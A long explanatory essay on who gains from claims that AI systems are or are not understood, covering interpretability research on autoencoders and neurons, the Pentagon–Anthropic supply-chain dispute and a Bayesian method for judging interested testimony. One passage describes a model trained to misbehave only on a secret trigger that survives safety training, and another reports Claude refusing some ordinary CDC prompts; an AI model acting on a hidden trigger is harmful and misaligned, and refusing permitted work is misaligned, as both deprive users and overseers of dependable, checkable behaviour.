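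Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even an autoencoder that broke a model's activity down perfectly might not beat an ordinary probe at this task, so losing to one was weak evidence of how well autoencoders work. DeepMind replied that the team had not changed course because of this experiment alone. Several other applications had failed, and if the method were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Marks's objection is fair for this test, but it doesn't explain the other failures.

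A related project, whose team included Nanda, had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked promising for tasks such as spotting poor data, but that simple methods did about as well. In an informal account, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that promising results "initially tricked" them. Each time they looked hard for a strong alternative, the improvement disappeared, which they found discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!" Researchers who hope a method will work can easily stop looking for alternatives after the first good result.

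These papers are evidence against the simple theory that researchers report whatever benefits them. The DeepMind report went against the team's interests by making its own earlier work look less valuable. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested somewhat too much in autoencoders. But the harm to the team was limited, because Google doesn't sell autoencoders and an editor of the forum LessWrong chose the report for special promotion partly because it was negative.

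Interpretability researchers may also be unusually willing to criticise themselves. Chris Potts of Stanford writes in his notes to a comic rap song, *Methodological disaster zone*, that they do a lot of hand-wringing about their methods and minor setbacks.

### Did Anthropic oversell its results in 2024?

In May 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. The paper reported millions of autoencoder features in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic promoted it widely, and *The New York Times* ran an article about it the same day.

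Casper, who later co-wrote the critique of evidence-based AI policy, had made ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier. In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, Casper (2024) judged that the paper had achieved three of them and gave it a score of −0.74. For each prediction, to which he had assigned a probability $p$, the paper earned $1-p$ points for achieving it or lost $p$ points for failing. The total equals the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities, so he must have expected about 3.74 successes. The paper fell less than one success short of that, and nothing happened that he had thought unlikely. The score is therefore weak support for his complaint that the paper "underperformed".

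Casper had a stronger argument about which items were missing. The paper showed that researchers could find safety-related features and use them to change the model's behaviour, but not that this worked better than existing methods. He also thought that broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" oversold the results, and that the paper should have cited earlier work on how researchers can mistake illusions for explanations. The quoted statement is accurate, but Heap and colleagues later showed that random models yield features with similar scores, so readers can conclude less from it than they might suppose.

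Casper began to suspect Anthropic of "safety washing", or presenting its research as safety work mainly for publicity. Other researchers replied that Anthropic had been open about the limits of the work. The paper discussed how hard it was to evaluate the features, and Chris Olah, who leads the team, told *The New York Times* that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us". One commenter added that only Anthropic could have tested the method on a model of that size, while outsiders could do many of the follow-up experiments.

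The two sides also argued about who was to blame for Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the black box problem was solved. Casper thought Anthropic's publicity had probably contributed. His critics blamed only the firm, and he accepted that this was basically fair, though he still wanted researchers to write more defensively. The firm made its claim in the autumn of 2023, so it can't have been reacting to the 2024 paper. Anthropic's earlier paper on a small model had come out about a month before, but the firm's letter didn't name any research.

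The paper's supporters were right about its text, which states the main limits. Casper had a better case about emphasis, since people who saw only the announcements would have learned more about the successes than the limits. He offered no direct evidence about motives, and he presented safety washing as a worry, not a finding. Anthropic's later publications don't fit a campaign of pure hype very well. For example, a 2025 study on the same Transformer Circuits Thread calls interpretability "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions".

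### How readable are neurons?

In October 2026 Cammarata, who works for the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the reason for using autoencoders. He argues that neurons were already readable and that superposition was the wrong explanation. He counts each neuron as two "poles", because its activity can be positive or negative and the two may have different meanings. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

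He thinks much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that start by detecting something sensible and then extend to related things. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then learned to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated.

Anthropic published related work the next month. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects when judged by its inputs, but its output is simple. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated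 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

That does not confirm the 90% estimate, because a neuron could do one job in a text about cooking and an unrelated job in a text about law without ever doing both at once. Other figures for how readable neurons are use still other measures. One comes from *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit*, a summary of work on a network design meant to make neurons clearer.

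| Source of the figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's SoLU work | Neurons for which a person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35%, rising to 60% with the new design |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Typical score out of 14 for neurons in a small model | 0 |
| OpenAI project, 2023 | Neurons interpretable by its most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |
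| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases with two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

The figures of 1.7% and 90%, three years apart, are hard to compare because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed in between. Cammarata says that his number depends on how much weight to give weak activity and on what counts as "one thing", and he warns against relying on it too heavily. The Chinese technology site Leiphone was less careful, announcing in a headline that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. Cammarata's essay gives a figure of 99–100%, but for the last layer of an improved image-recognition network, not for language models.

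Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) offer firmer measurements in Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity in those subnetworks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.

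Even with that impressive accuracy, the judge would raise many false alarms for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge has the same error rate on active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic, a more cautious claim than the slogan that networks are "already clean".

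In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an outside group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models. The group allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in error and counted the neurons that had to be kept. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token and the largest about 286,000, so a 500-token answer from the largest involves 143 million neuron activations. In the model Goodfire had tested, the group found that 12% of the active neurons were needed, not 7.8%, once it included a subnetwork that is always switched on.

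The outsiders claim more in their title than they tested. Their experiment measures how many neurons a model uses, not how many jobs each neuron has, and they say they haven't yet tested the 90% estimate. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think Cammarata may be right that superposition isn't the cause. Packing unrelated features into the same neurons everywhere would create too much interference, though Linsefors still expects something like it in the channel that carries information between layers.

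### What follows, and how much Goodfire's interest matters

If most neurons have one main function, researchers can study a model directly without first training an autoencoder. That would save money and remove a source of error, since an autoencoder only approximates the model. It wouldn't by itself let anyone explain an answer that depends on millions of activations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested practical uses of neurons. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features had done worse than a probe at DeepMind. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model, and helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge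 instead of removing it. A company that relied on such a method could sincerely but wrongly tell a regulator that its model no longer had the knowledge.

Goodfire sells interpretability, so it gains if customers believe that models are readable. But Cammarata's essay undermines work that the company once promoted. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* described its own autoencoder as state-of-the-art, and Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* says that the company's chief executive, Eric Ho, discussed "breakthrough results in resolving superposition" by this method. Cammarata also found the best-known example of superposition with Olah in 2019, and he now says they misread it.

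These reversals count in his favour, but less than they first seem to. Goodfire used to say that autoencoders could untangle a network, and its researcher now says there was little to untangle. Either way, customers hear that a company like Goodfire can read their models. Anthropic's researchers have reversed their view of neurons too, and the company also benefits from appearing to understand its products.

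The commercial interest is a good reason to look closely at the definitions, especially since Cammarata admits that the thresholds affect the result. But the estimate shouldn't be dismissed because of that interest, since Qwen3-32B's weights are public and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the audit. The group behind the 23-model comparison plans to label neurons itself and see whether it gets 90%.

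## What governments and regulators gain from either claim

Governments both regulate AI and use it, so they have interests of their own, apart from those of the companies, campaigners and researchers who try to persuade them. An agency that wants new powers, or a reason to wait, can point out how little anyone understands AI systems, while one that wants to buy and use a system needs to believe that somebody knows how it will behave. A large government usually has both motives, and in early 2026 one American department took both positions within a week.

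### Powers, budgets and reasons to wait

The British government set up the forerunner of the AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The institute would have less to do if experts already understood advanced AI, so its warning that models are becoming harder to oversee serves its interests. But the warning is based on tests whose methods other researchers can criticise, and it would be guesswork to suggest that the institute slanted those tests to protect its budget.

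The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also used a lack of knowledge to argue for stronger powers. In its 2024 report, it found that there were no agreed warning signs for catastrophic risks, which it called an "intelligence blind spot". It recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and investigatory powers for some regulators. Self-interest explains little here, because the committee would not have received the new powers itself and it told ministers that fears of a threat to all human life were exaggerated.

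Four days later the government used the same lack of knowledge as a reason not to legislate yet. In its response to a consultation on AI regulation, it said that every country would eventually need to legislate "once understanding of risk has matured", but it gave no date. Waiting can be wise, and the Lords recalled the Red Flag Act of 1865, which made someone walk in front of each motor car with a flag. But they also pointed out that seat belts date from 1885 and British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983. A minister who dislikes a rule for other reasons can always ask for more understanding first, though nothing in the response proves that this happened.

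Officials who don't understand a technology have to ask people who do, many of whom work for the companies that make it. The Lords committee saw this as a route to regulatory capture. Capture can happen without bribery if officials with little technical knowledge come to rely on a small group of industry experts. The committee called the risk "real and growing" and noted that the developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them.

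The committee asked for safeguards in the science ministry and the institute, and for more openness about how senior appointees from industry handle conflicts of interest, some of which it considered unavoidable. It also thought it would be naïve to rely on a few firms' voluntary commitments. It was warning of a risk and did not find that any company had already captured British policy. Its report did not adopt Andreessen Horowitz's claim about black boxes, which shows that officials can resist capture.

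### Buying what nobody can fully explain

In July 2025 the White House wrote in *America's AI Action Plan* that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are "poorly understood". It added that their unpredictability makes them hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. In the same plan, it told federal agencies to give language models to all employees whose work could benefit from them.

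The two positions are compatible. A clerk can draft letters with a chatbot that nobody can explain, and the plan also proposed government research on interpretability. The tension is greater in the armed forces. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, in a memorandum with the subheading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

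Agencies can approve a system without understanding its internal computations, as the Pentagon did with Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work, and in July Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version on prompts that imitated real tasks. These checks covered the company, hosting security and the model's behaviour. The Pentagon had not identified Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk until March 2026.

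### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic gave military users looser terms than its other customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked it to drop every restriction, and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave".

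On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses of it. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger and a necessity. These positions can be reconciled, since a buyer who depends on a product has the most reason to worry that its supplier may refuse. But Hegseth said nothing at the meeting about the model being unsafe or open to tampering.

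Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Three days later, Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the written justification in a four-page memo. He argued that without the designation, the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Two days after that, he wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

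### What each side had to claim about control

| Question | The department | Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic alter or disable a model already in military use? | Yes, even in the middle of an operation | No, it has no access | The department produced no evidence of access and backed away from the claim |
| Can such a model change over time? | It could degrade as Anthropic adds data | No, it stays fixed until a new model replaces it | Anthropic's evidence went unanswered |
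| Could Anthropic build unwanted behaviour into a new version? | Yes, and secretly | The department can test each version first | The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's influence was a risk |
| Is Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons? | The military must be free to decide | No | Neither ruling turned on this |

Michael's phrase combined two claims that need different evidence. The first, that Claude is a black box, concerns its internal computations, and Anthropic has often said that it understands little of them. Engineers can test the second, that Anthropic controls a copy running on military systems, by checking whether the connections give it access. Calling Claude a black box made the question of control seem just as hard to answer.

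Anthropic had to claim that it knew enough about Claude to call it unfit for a task, but had no power over it after delivery. Those claims are consistent, because a carmaker can know that a car handles badly on ice without being able to control one it has sold. Anthropic also told the court that the government's measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. When a supplier says that its product isn't good enough for a lucrative job, that is stronger evidence than a claim that serves its interests. It isn't conclusive here, since Anthropic also had moral objections and a reputation for firmness may attract other customers.

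Anthropic's argument was weakest on future models, and the department's technical worry about them was reasonable. Ordinary tests would catch a model that often refused orders, but probably not one trained to misbehave only on a secret cue. If the cue were four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, a tester would face $50{,}000^4 \approx 6 \times 10^{18}$ possible sequences. In 2024 Anthropic's own researchers showed that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training.

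The worry applied to every other supplier too, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining reason to single out Anthropic was a lack of trust in the company. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested at the appeal hearing in May that trust was the main issue, and spoke of an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations. But the department's demand would not have addressed its worry. Hegseth had threatened the designation if Anthropic refused to sign a clause, and a company that meant to tamper with its model in secret would have signed the clause and could still have tampered.

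The department had better grounds for worrying about open interference. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested officials could call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits, which would work poorly in a battle. Also in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic's choices had interfered with the agency's work, although the company helped fix the problem and the court record contains no sign of malice.

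### Two courts, two definitions

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The older law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the term more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it.

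On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on the older law. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. There was direct evidence of motive in Hegseth's announcement, which accused the company of "arrogance", and in Michael's memo, which listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. A week later Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. The designation under the 2018 law was indeed still in force.

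The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever their motive. Anthropic said that it had no remote kill switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". Unlike Lin, they found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

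The ruling is poor evidence about Claude itself, because the judges asked only whether the department had enough support for its conclusion and did not find that Anthropic would misuse its influence. The ruling matters mainly for other suppliers, since every AI developer shapes its models through training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. We can only infer that the department wanted this power over its suppliers, but Hegseth did tell Anthropic that its other vendors "would never hold any veto power".

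Even if the risk was real, the department had a milder option. At the May hearing, the judges asked about alternatives and whether the "black box" nature of the technology justified the designation, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the government could just not buy the model, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Amodei had already offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The majority thought Hegseth was entitled to a clean break because studying every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain.

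On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians support the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in place, and in mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing.

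### When officials blame the computer

After an agency has deployed a system, opacity can protect the officials who use it. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer for people in her position, has said that nurses told his clients the computer had made the decision.

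The algorithm was much simpler than a neural network. It used about 60 facts about each person to sort people into groups, and anyone with the rules could have worked through a case on paper. When De Liban's clients sued, the case revealed that the software didn't properly account for diabetes and handled cerebral palsy wrongly. The nurses' answer was true, but it left out a reason that the state could have found.

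In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a state judge barred Arkansas in 2018 from using the algorithm because the department had adopted it without following the required rule-making procedure. The dispute did not depend on how the algorithm worked. The nurses probably had no better explanation to give. The department stood to gain from their answer, since people who don't know the reason for a decision find it hard to appeal it, but these facts don't show that the department wanted that result. Even with a language model, the department would have known who chose the system and whether a nurse could overrule it.

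### Governments that gain from ambiguity

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics argues that governments treat opacity as a resource. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act contained strict demands for explainability in high-risk systems. Tran thinks these may become largely symbolic, because the final law permits disclosure only when it is "strictly necessary" and doesn't define that standard. European policymakers and companies had worried that strict rules would hurt them in competition with America and China. That worry is a documented motive for protecting trade secrets, a form of secrecy that legislators could reverse. It doesn't show that anyone wanted models whose computations nobody can explain.

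Tran writes mainly about countries between America and China, such as South Korea, Singapore and India. The two powers can't reliably check each other's claims about their AI systems, so a third country with good technology and trusted institutions can gain influence by certifying systems and translating between the two sets of rules. It also has a reason to keep its own position vague. If it commits early to one side's standards, it may lose access to the other's chips and markets, or find that it has backed the losing technology. Tran concludes that states "may deliberately cultivate ambiguity", for instance by delaying commitments.

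This is a theory about what governments would gain from delay. A government might also delay because it didn't know which rules would work. Without internal documents, the best sign that a delay was strategic would be that the government stayed vague about questions its own experts had already answered.

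## How an outsider can test a claim about understanding

A journalist, a juror or a hospital manager who hears a claim about an AI system usually can't examine the model. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how non-experts can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at the experts' arguments, who else agrees with them, their credentials, their interests and their past record. Interests are among the easiest of these to discover, so outsiders may check who pays the speaker and neglect the rest.

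### How much a motive should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a motive weakens testimony. Let $H$ be the claim and $E$ the event that somebody states it. An outsider who gave the claim the probability $P(H)$ beforehand should now give it the probability

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,(1 - P(H))}$$

Suppose a hospital manager thinks it 70% likely that a diagnostic system misses fewer than 2% of strokes. The maker then says that it does. The maker profits from saying so, and would say it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. The manager's belief should barely move:

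$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.7}{0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

If a competitor's engineer says the same thing, that is a statement against interest, meaning one that works against the speaker's own interests. The engineer might say it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false, which would raise the manager's belief to about 0.97. The engineer is less likely than the maker to say it even when it is true, but the engineer's statement is stronger evidence because the engineer is 12 times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false, compared with only about 1.2 times for the maker.

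| Speaker | Chance of making the claim if true | Chance if false | Belief after hearing it | Belief if the speaker stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from the claim | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Would make it regardless | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Loses by the claim | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

A speaker's motive for making a claim is not enough to show that the claim is false. If the speaker would make the claim whether or not it were true, the manager's belief should stay at 0.70. It should fall only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. The last column shows that an interested speaker's silence can be more informative than their words. If a maker that would nearly always boast about its error rate doesn't mention it, the manager should become much more doubtful.

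These probabilities are invented, but medical researchers have measured how much a sponsor's interest matters. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, the first ratio would imply about 76% for sponsored ones. That justifies giving sponsored results less weight, but dismissing them all would discard a lot of good evidence.

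Goldman describes a 1999 study of new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that difference may not be due to bias, since companies have reason to pay for trials of their most promising drugs.

A motive doesn't reliably predict the direction of an error. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs and found that they looked more effective in the studies without industry money. The industry-sponsored papers still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though chance could explain that difference. Cochrane also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies. A reader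 who suspects a sponsor's influence should therefore read the results before the conclusions.

An outsider can look beyond the speaker's motive by asking five questions about the claim and its evidence. None requires access to the model.

### Which part of the system is the claim about?

A claim to understand an AI system may concern its architecture and training, its training data, its behaviour, its internal computations or the design choices of the people who run it. An outsider can find out which by asking what the speaker would be unable to do if the claim were false. A bank that says it understands its fraud detector might answer that it could not say how many honest customers the detector blocks. Its claim is then about behaviour, and its records can support it. If the bank instead answers that it could not say why the detector blocked a particular customer, its claim is about internal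 computations and is much harder to support.

An outsider should ask which version of the system and which tasks the claim covers. If the speaker won't say, no evidence could count against the claim. It might still be true, but nobody should rely on it.

### What would it take to find out?

When a company claims not to know something about its AI system, an outsider can ask whether a competent expert with no stake in the company could find the answer in the company's files. If so, the company is keeping a secret. If not, the outsider can ask whether the expert could find the answer by running a test, given money and time. If so, the company has chosen not to know, or could at least end its ignorance. If neither the files nor a test would provide the answer, the ignorance is due to inherent opacity.

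An outsider can judge whether a gap in understanding is a choice without running any tests, because the judgment depends mostly on what kind of work would close the gap. Finding out how often a hiring system rejects women over 50 requires the system's records. Finding out how often a chatbot gets birthdays wrong requires a list of birthdays and time to check its answers. Explaining why it got one of them wrong requires research that might fail. If only a very expensive test could close a gap, leaving it open is hardly a choice.

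In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone recommends that when a vendor says it can't disclose something, outsiders ask what that particular disclosure would compromise. If the vendor calls its error rate proprietary, it has admitted that it has one. If it says the system is too complex to explain, that complexity is no reason it can't count the people the system turned down.

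Another common reply is that people would cheat if they knew how a system judged them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that this is a serious risk only under four conditions. The system must rely on a loose substitute for what the decision-maker wants to know. People must be able to change the characteristic the system looks at. The change must be worth the effort and expense, and it must leave them no better qualified than before.

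A charity might want to hire people devoted to community service. If its software screens for ten hours of volunteering, an applicant can fake devotion in a weekend. If it screens for ten hours a week over five years, faking would take about 2,600 hours and hardly anyone would bother, so the charity can safely publish the stricter rule. The four conditions concern decisions about people, and developers have a stronger case for secrecy elsewhere. For example, publishing a prompt that makes a model help with cyberattacks is dangerous because anyone can copy it with no effort.

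### Does the speaker tell everyone the same thing?

Companies describe the same system in advertisements, technical reports, court papers, answers to regulators and documents for investors. An outsider can collect these statements and note each one's date and which version and part of the system it describes. Two statements conflict only if they match on all three. For example, a company contradicts itself if it tells customers that its hiring software rejects men and women at equal rates and, in the same month, tells a regulator that it has never compared them. But a company can tell customers its error rate and tell a court that it can't explain one particular error without contradicting itself, because the two statements are about different things.

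If a company's statements contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The statement that hurt the company's interests more is usually more likely to be true.

Statements to investors are useful evidence because a company that misleads investors can be sued, but outsiders may have to wait to read them. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. The public version of such a document includes a long list of risks. A general warning that the company can't fully predict its models is weak evidence of candour, since it also protects the company if investors later sue. An admission that a named product failed a particular test would do the company more harm, so it would deserve more weight.

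### What has the speaker predicted?

Someone who understands a system should be able to say in advance what it will do. Goldman explains that such predictions are valuable to people without expertise because they can check the outcome themselves. In 2000, only an expert could judge whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something, even if nobody else can follow the reasoning.

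A prediction should also beat a simpler method. Suppose a company says it can tell from a chatbot's internal activity when an answer will be wrong. The chatbot answers 1,000 new questions and gets 100 wrong. The company's method flags 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong. The method has therefore classified 92% of the answers correctly, only two percentage points more than if it had flagged nothing.

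That comparison is a little unfair to the company, because flagging 100 answers at random would catch only about ten of the errors. But if a clerk flags 100 answers just because they are about refunds, and 55 of them are wrong, the method based on internal activity is hardly better than the clerk's rule. In that case, the company has shown little understanding of the network. The company should therefore state which comparison it will use before seeing the answers.

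Successful predictions on new cases are enough to test a claim about behaviour, but a claim about internal computations also needs an intervention. The company should predict which answers will change and which will stay the same, then change the activity it thinks causes the errors. It should then make a random change of the same size, which should not have the same effect. Another good check is to run the whole method on a network with random weights, since explanations of such networks have looked convincing even though the networks had learned nothing.

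Without running the test themselves, an outsider can ask whether the company published its predictions beforehand, whether somebody else chose the questions, and how many earlier attempts the company left out. A company that wants to keep its predictions confidential can publish a digital fingerprint of the prediction file first and release the file after the test. Anyone can then check that the company didn't alter it. If someone claims that something can't be done, the outsider can ask them for a record of what they tried.

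Success supports the claim only for the kind of case in the test, as the misuse of the 1980 letter on opioids showed.

### Who agrees, even though it costs them?

Agreement among experts is valuable only if they reached their opinions at least partly on their own. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He proves with Bayes' rule that the followers add nothing. If speakers $X$ and $Y$ both state the claim $H$, their statements together multiply the odds that it is true by

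$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Here $P(Y \mid X, H)$ is the chance that $Y$ makes the claim if $X has made it and it is true. If $Y$ always repeats $X$, the numerator and denominator of the second fraction are both 1, and $Y$'s statement adds no evidence. The same is true if $Y$ repeats $X$ only 40% of the time, as long as $Y$ is equally likely to do so whether $X$ is right or wrong.

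Suppose ten companies with the same interests as the maker of the stroke system vouch for it. The hospital manager's belief should rise from 0.7 to about 0.93 if each company has checked independently, but only to 0.73 if nine of them are repeating the first. For this reason, the signatures on an open letter may be weak evidence. John Carmack, for example, admitted that he hadn't proofread the one he signed.

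A whole field can also share a bias. Goldman notes that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders, so agreement within the field doesn't remove the problem. It helps to find people with opposing interests. When they agree, nearly all the value of their agreement comes from the one who loses by agreeing. In the stroke example, the engineer's word alone raises the manager's belief to 0.966, and adding the maker's raises it only to 0.971.

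Agreement between opponents is weaker evidence when both sides gain from the claim. The head of an AI company and a campaigner for a halt to AI development disagree about most things, but both may gain from saying that nobody understands these systems. The same statement would count for more from a company that sells explanations of AI models, because the admission would hurt its business.

Economists have asked whether a decision-maker can learn the truth by letting rivals argue. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) found that competition is not generally enough if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though strongly opposed interests can help. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the model, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. The model assumes that this party can prove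 it. In disputes about AI, the people who want a fact known often don't have the information to prove it. The campaign group noyb wanted to establish what OpenAI could correct in ChatGPT, but OpenAI had the records.

### Systems that make decisions about people

Cofone and Strandburg propose a more specific test for systems that decide who gets a loan, a job interview or medical cover. They treat the company or agency that runs such a system as an agent of the public, because the law requires it to decide fairly and it knows far more about the system than anyone else. Like any agent, it may put in less effort where nobody is checking, then resist disclosure to hide this.

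Their test starts with two sets of figures. One is how the outcomes differ between groups of people. The other is the error profile, meaning how often the system wrongly refuses people, how often it wrongly accepts them, and how these errors fall on each group. Cofone and Strandburg argue that publishing such figures reveals no trade secrets and helps nobody cheat. What the decision-maker must do next depends on the figures:

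| What the figures show | What follows |
|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind in any group | Little sign of neglect, and the strongest case for protecting trade secrets |
| Many errors of both kinds | Broad disclosure, since there is little worth copying or cheating |
| A moderate number of errors, mostly of one kind | The decision-maker must justify the imbalance |
| More errors, or a worse kind of error, for some groups | A presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker can rebut |
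| No figures at all | A warning in itself, and possibly a reason to stop using the system |

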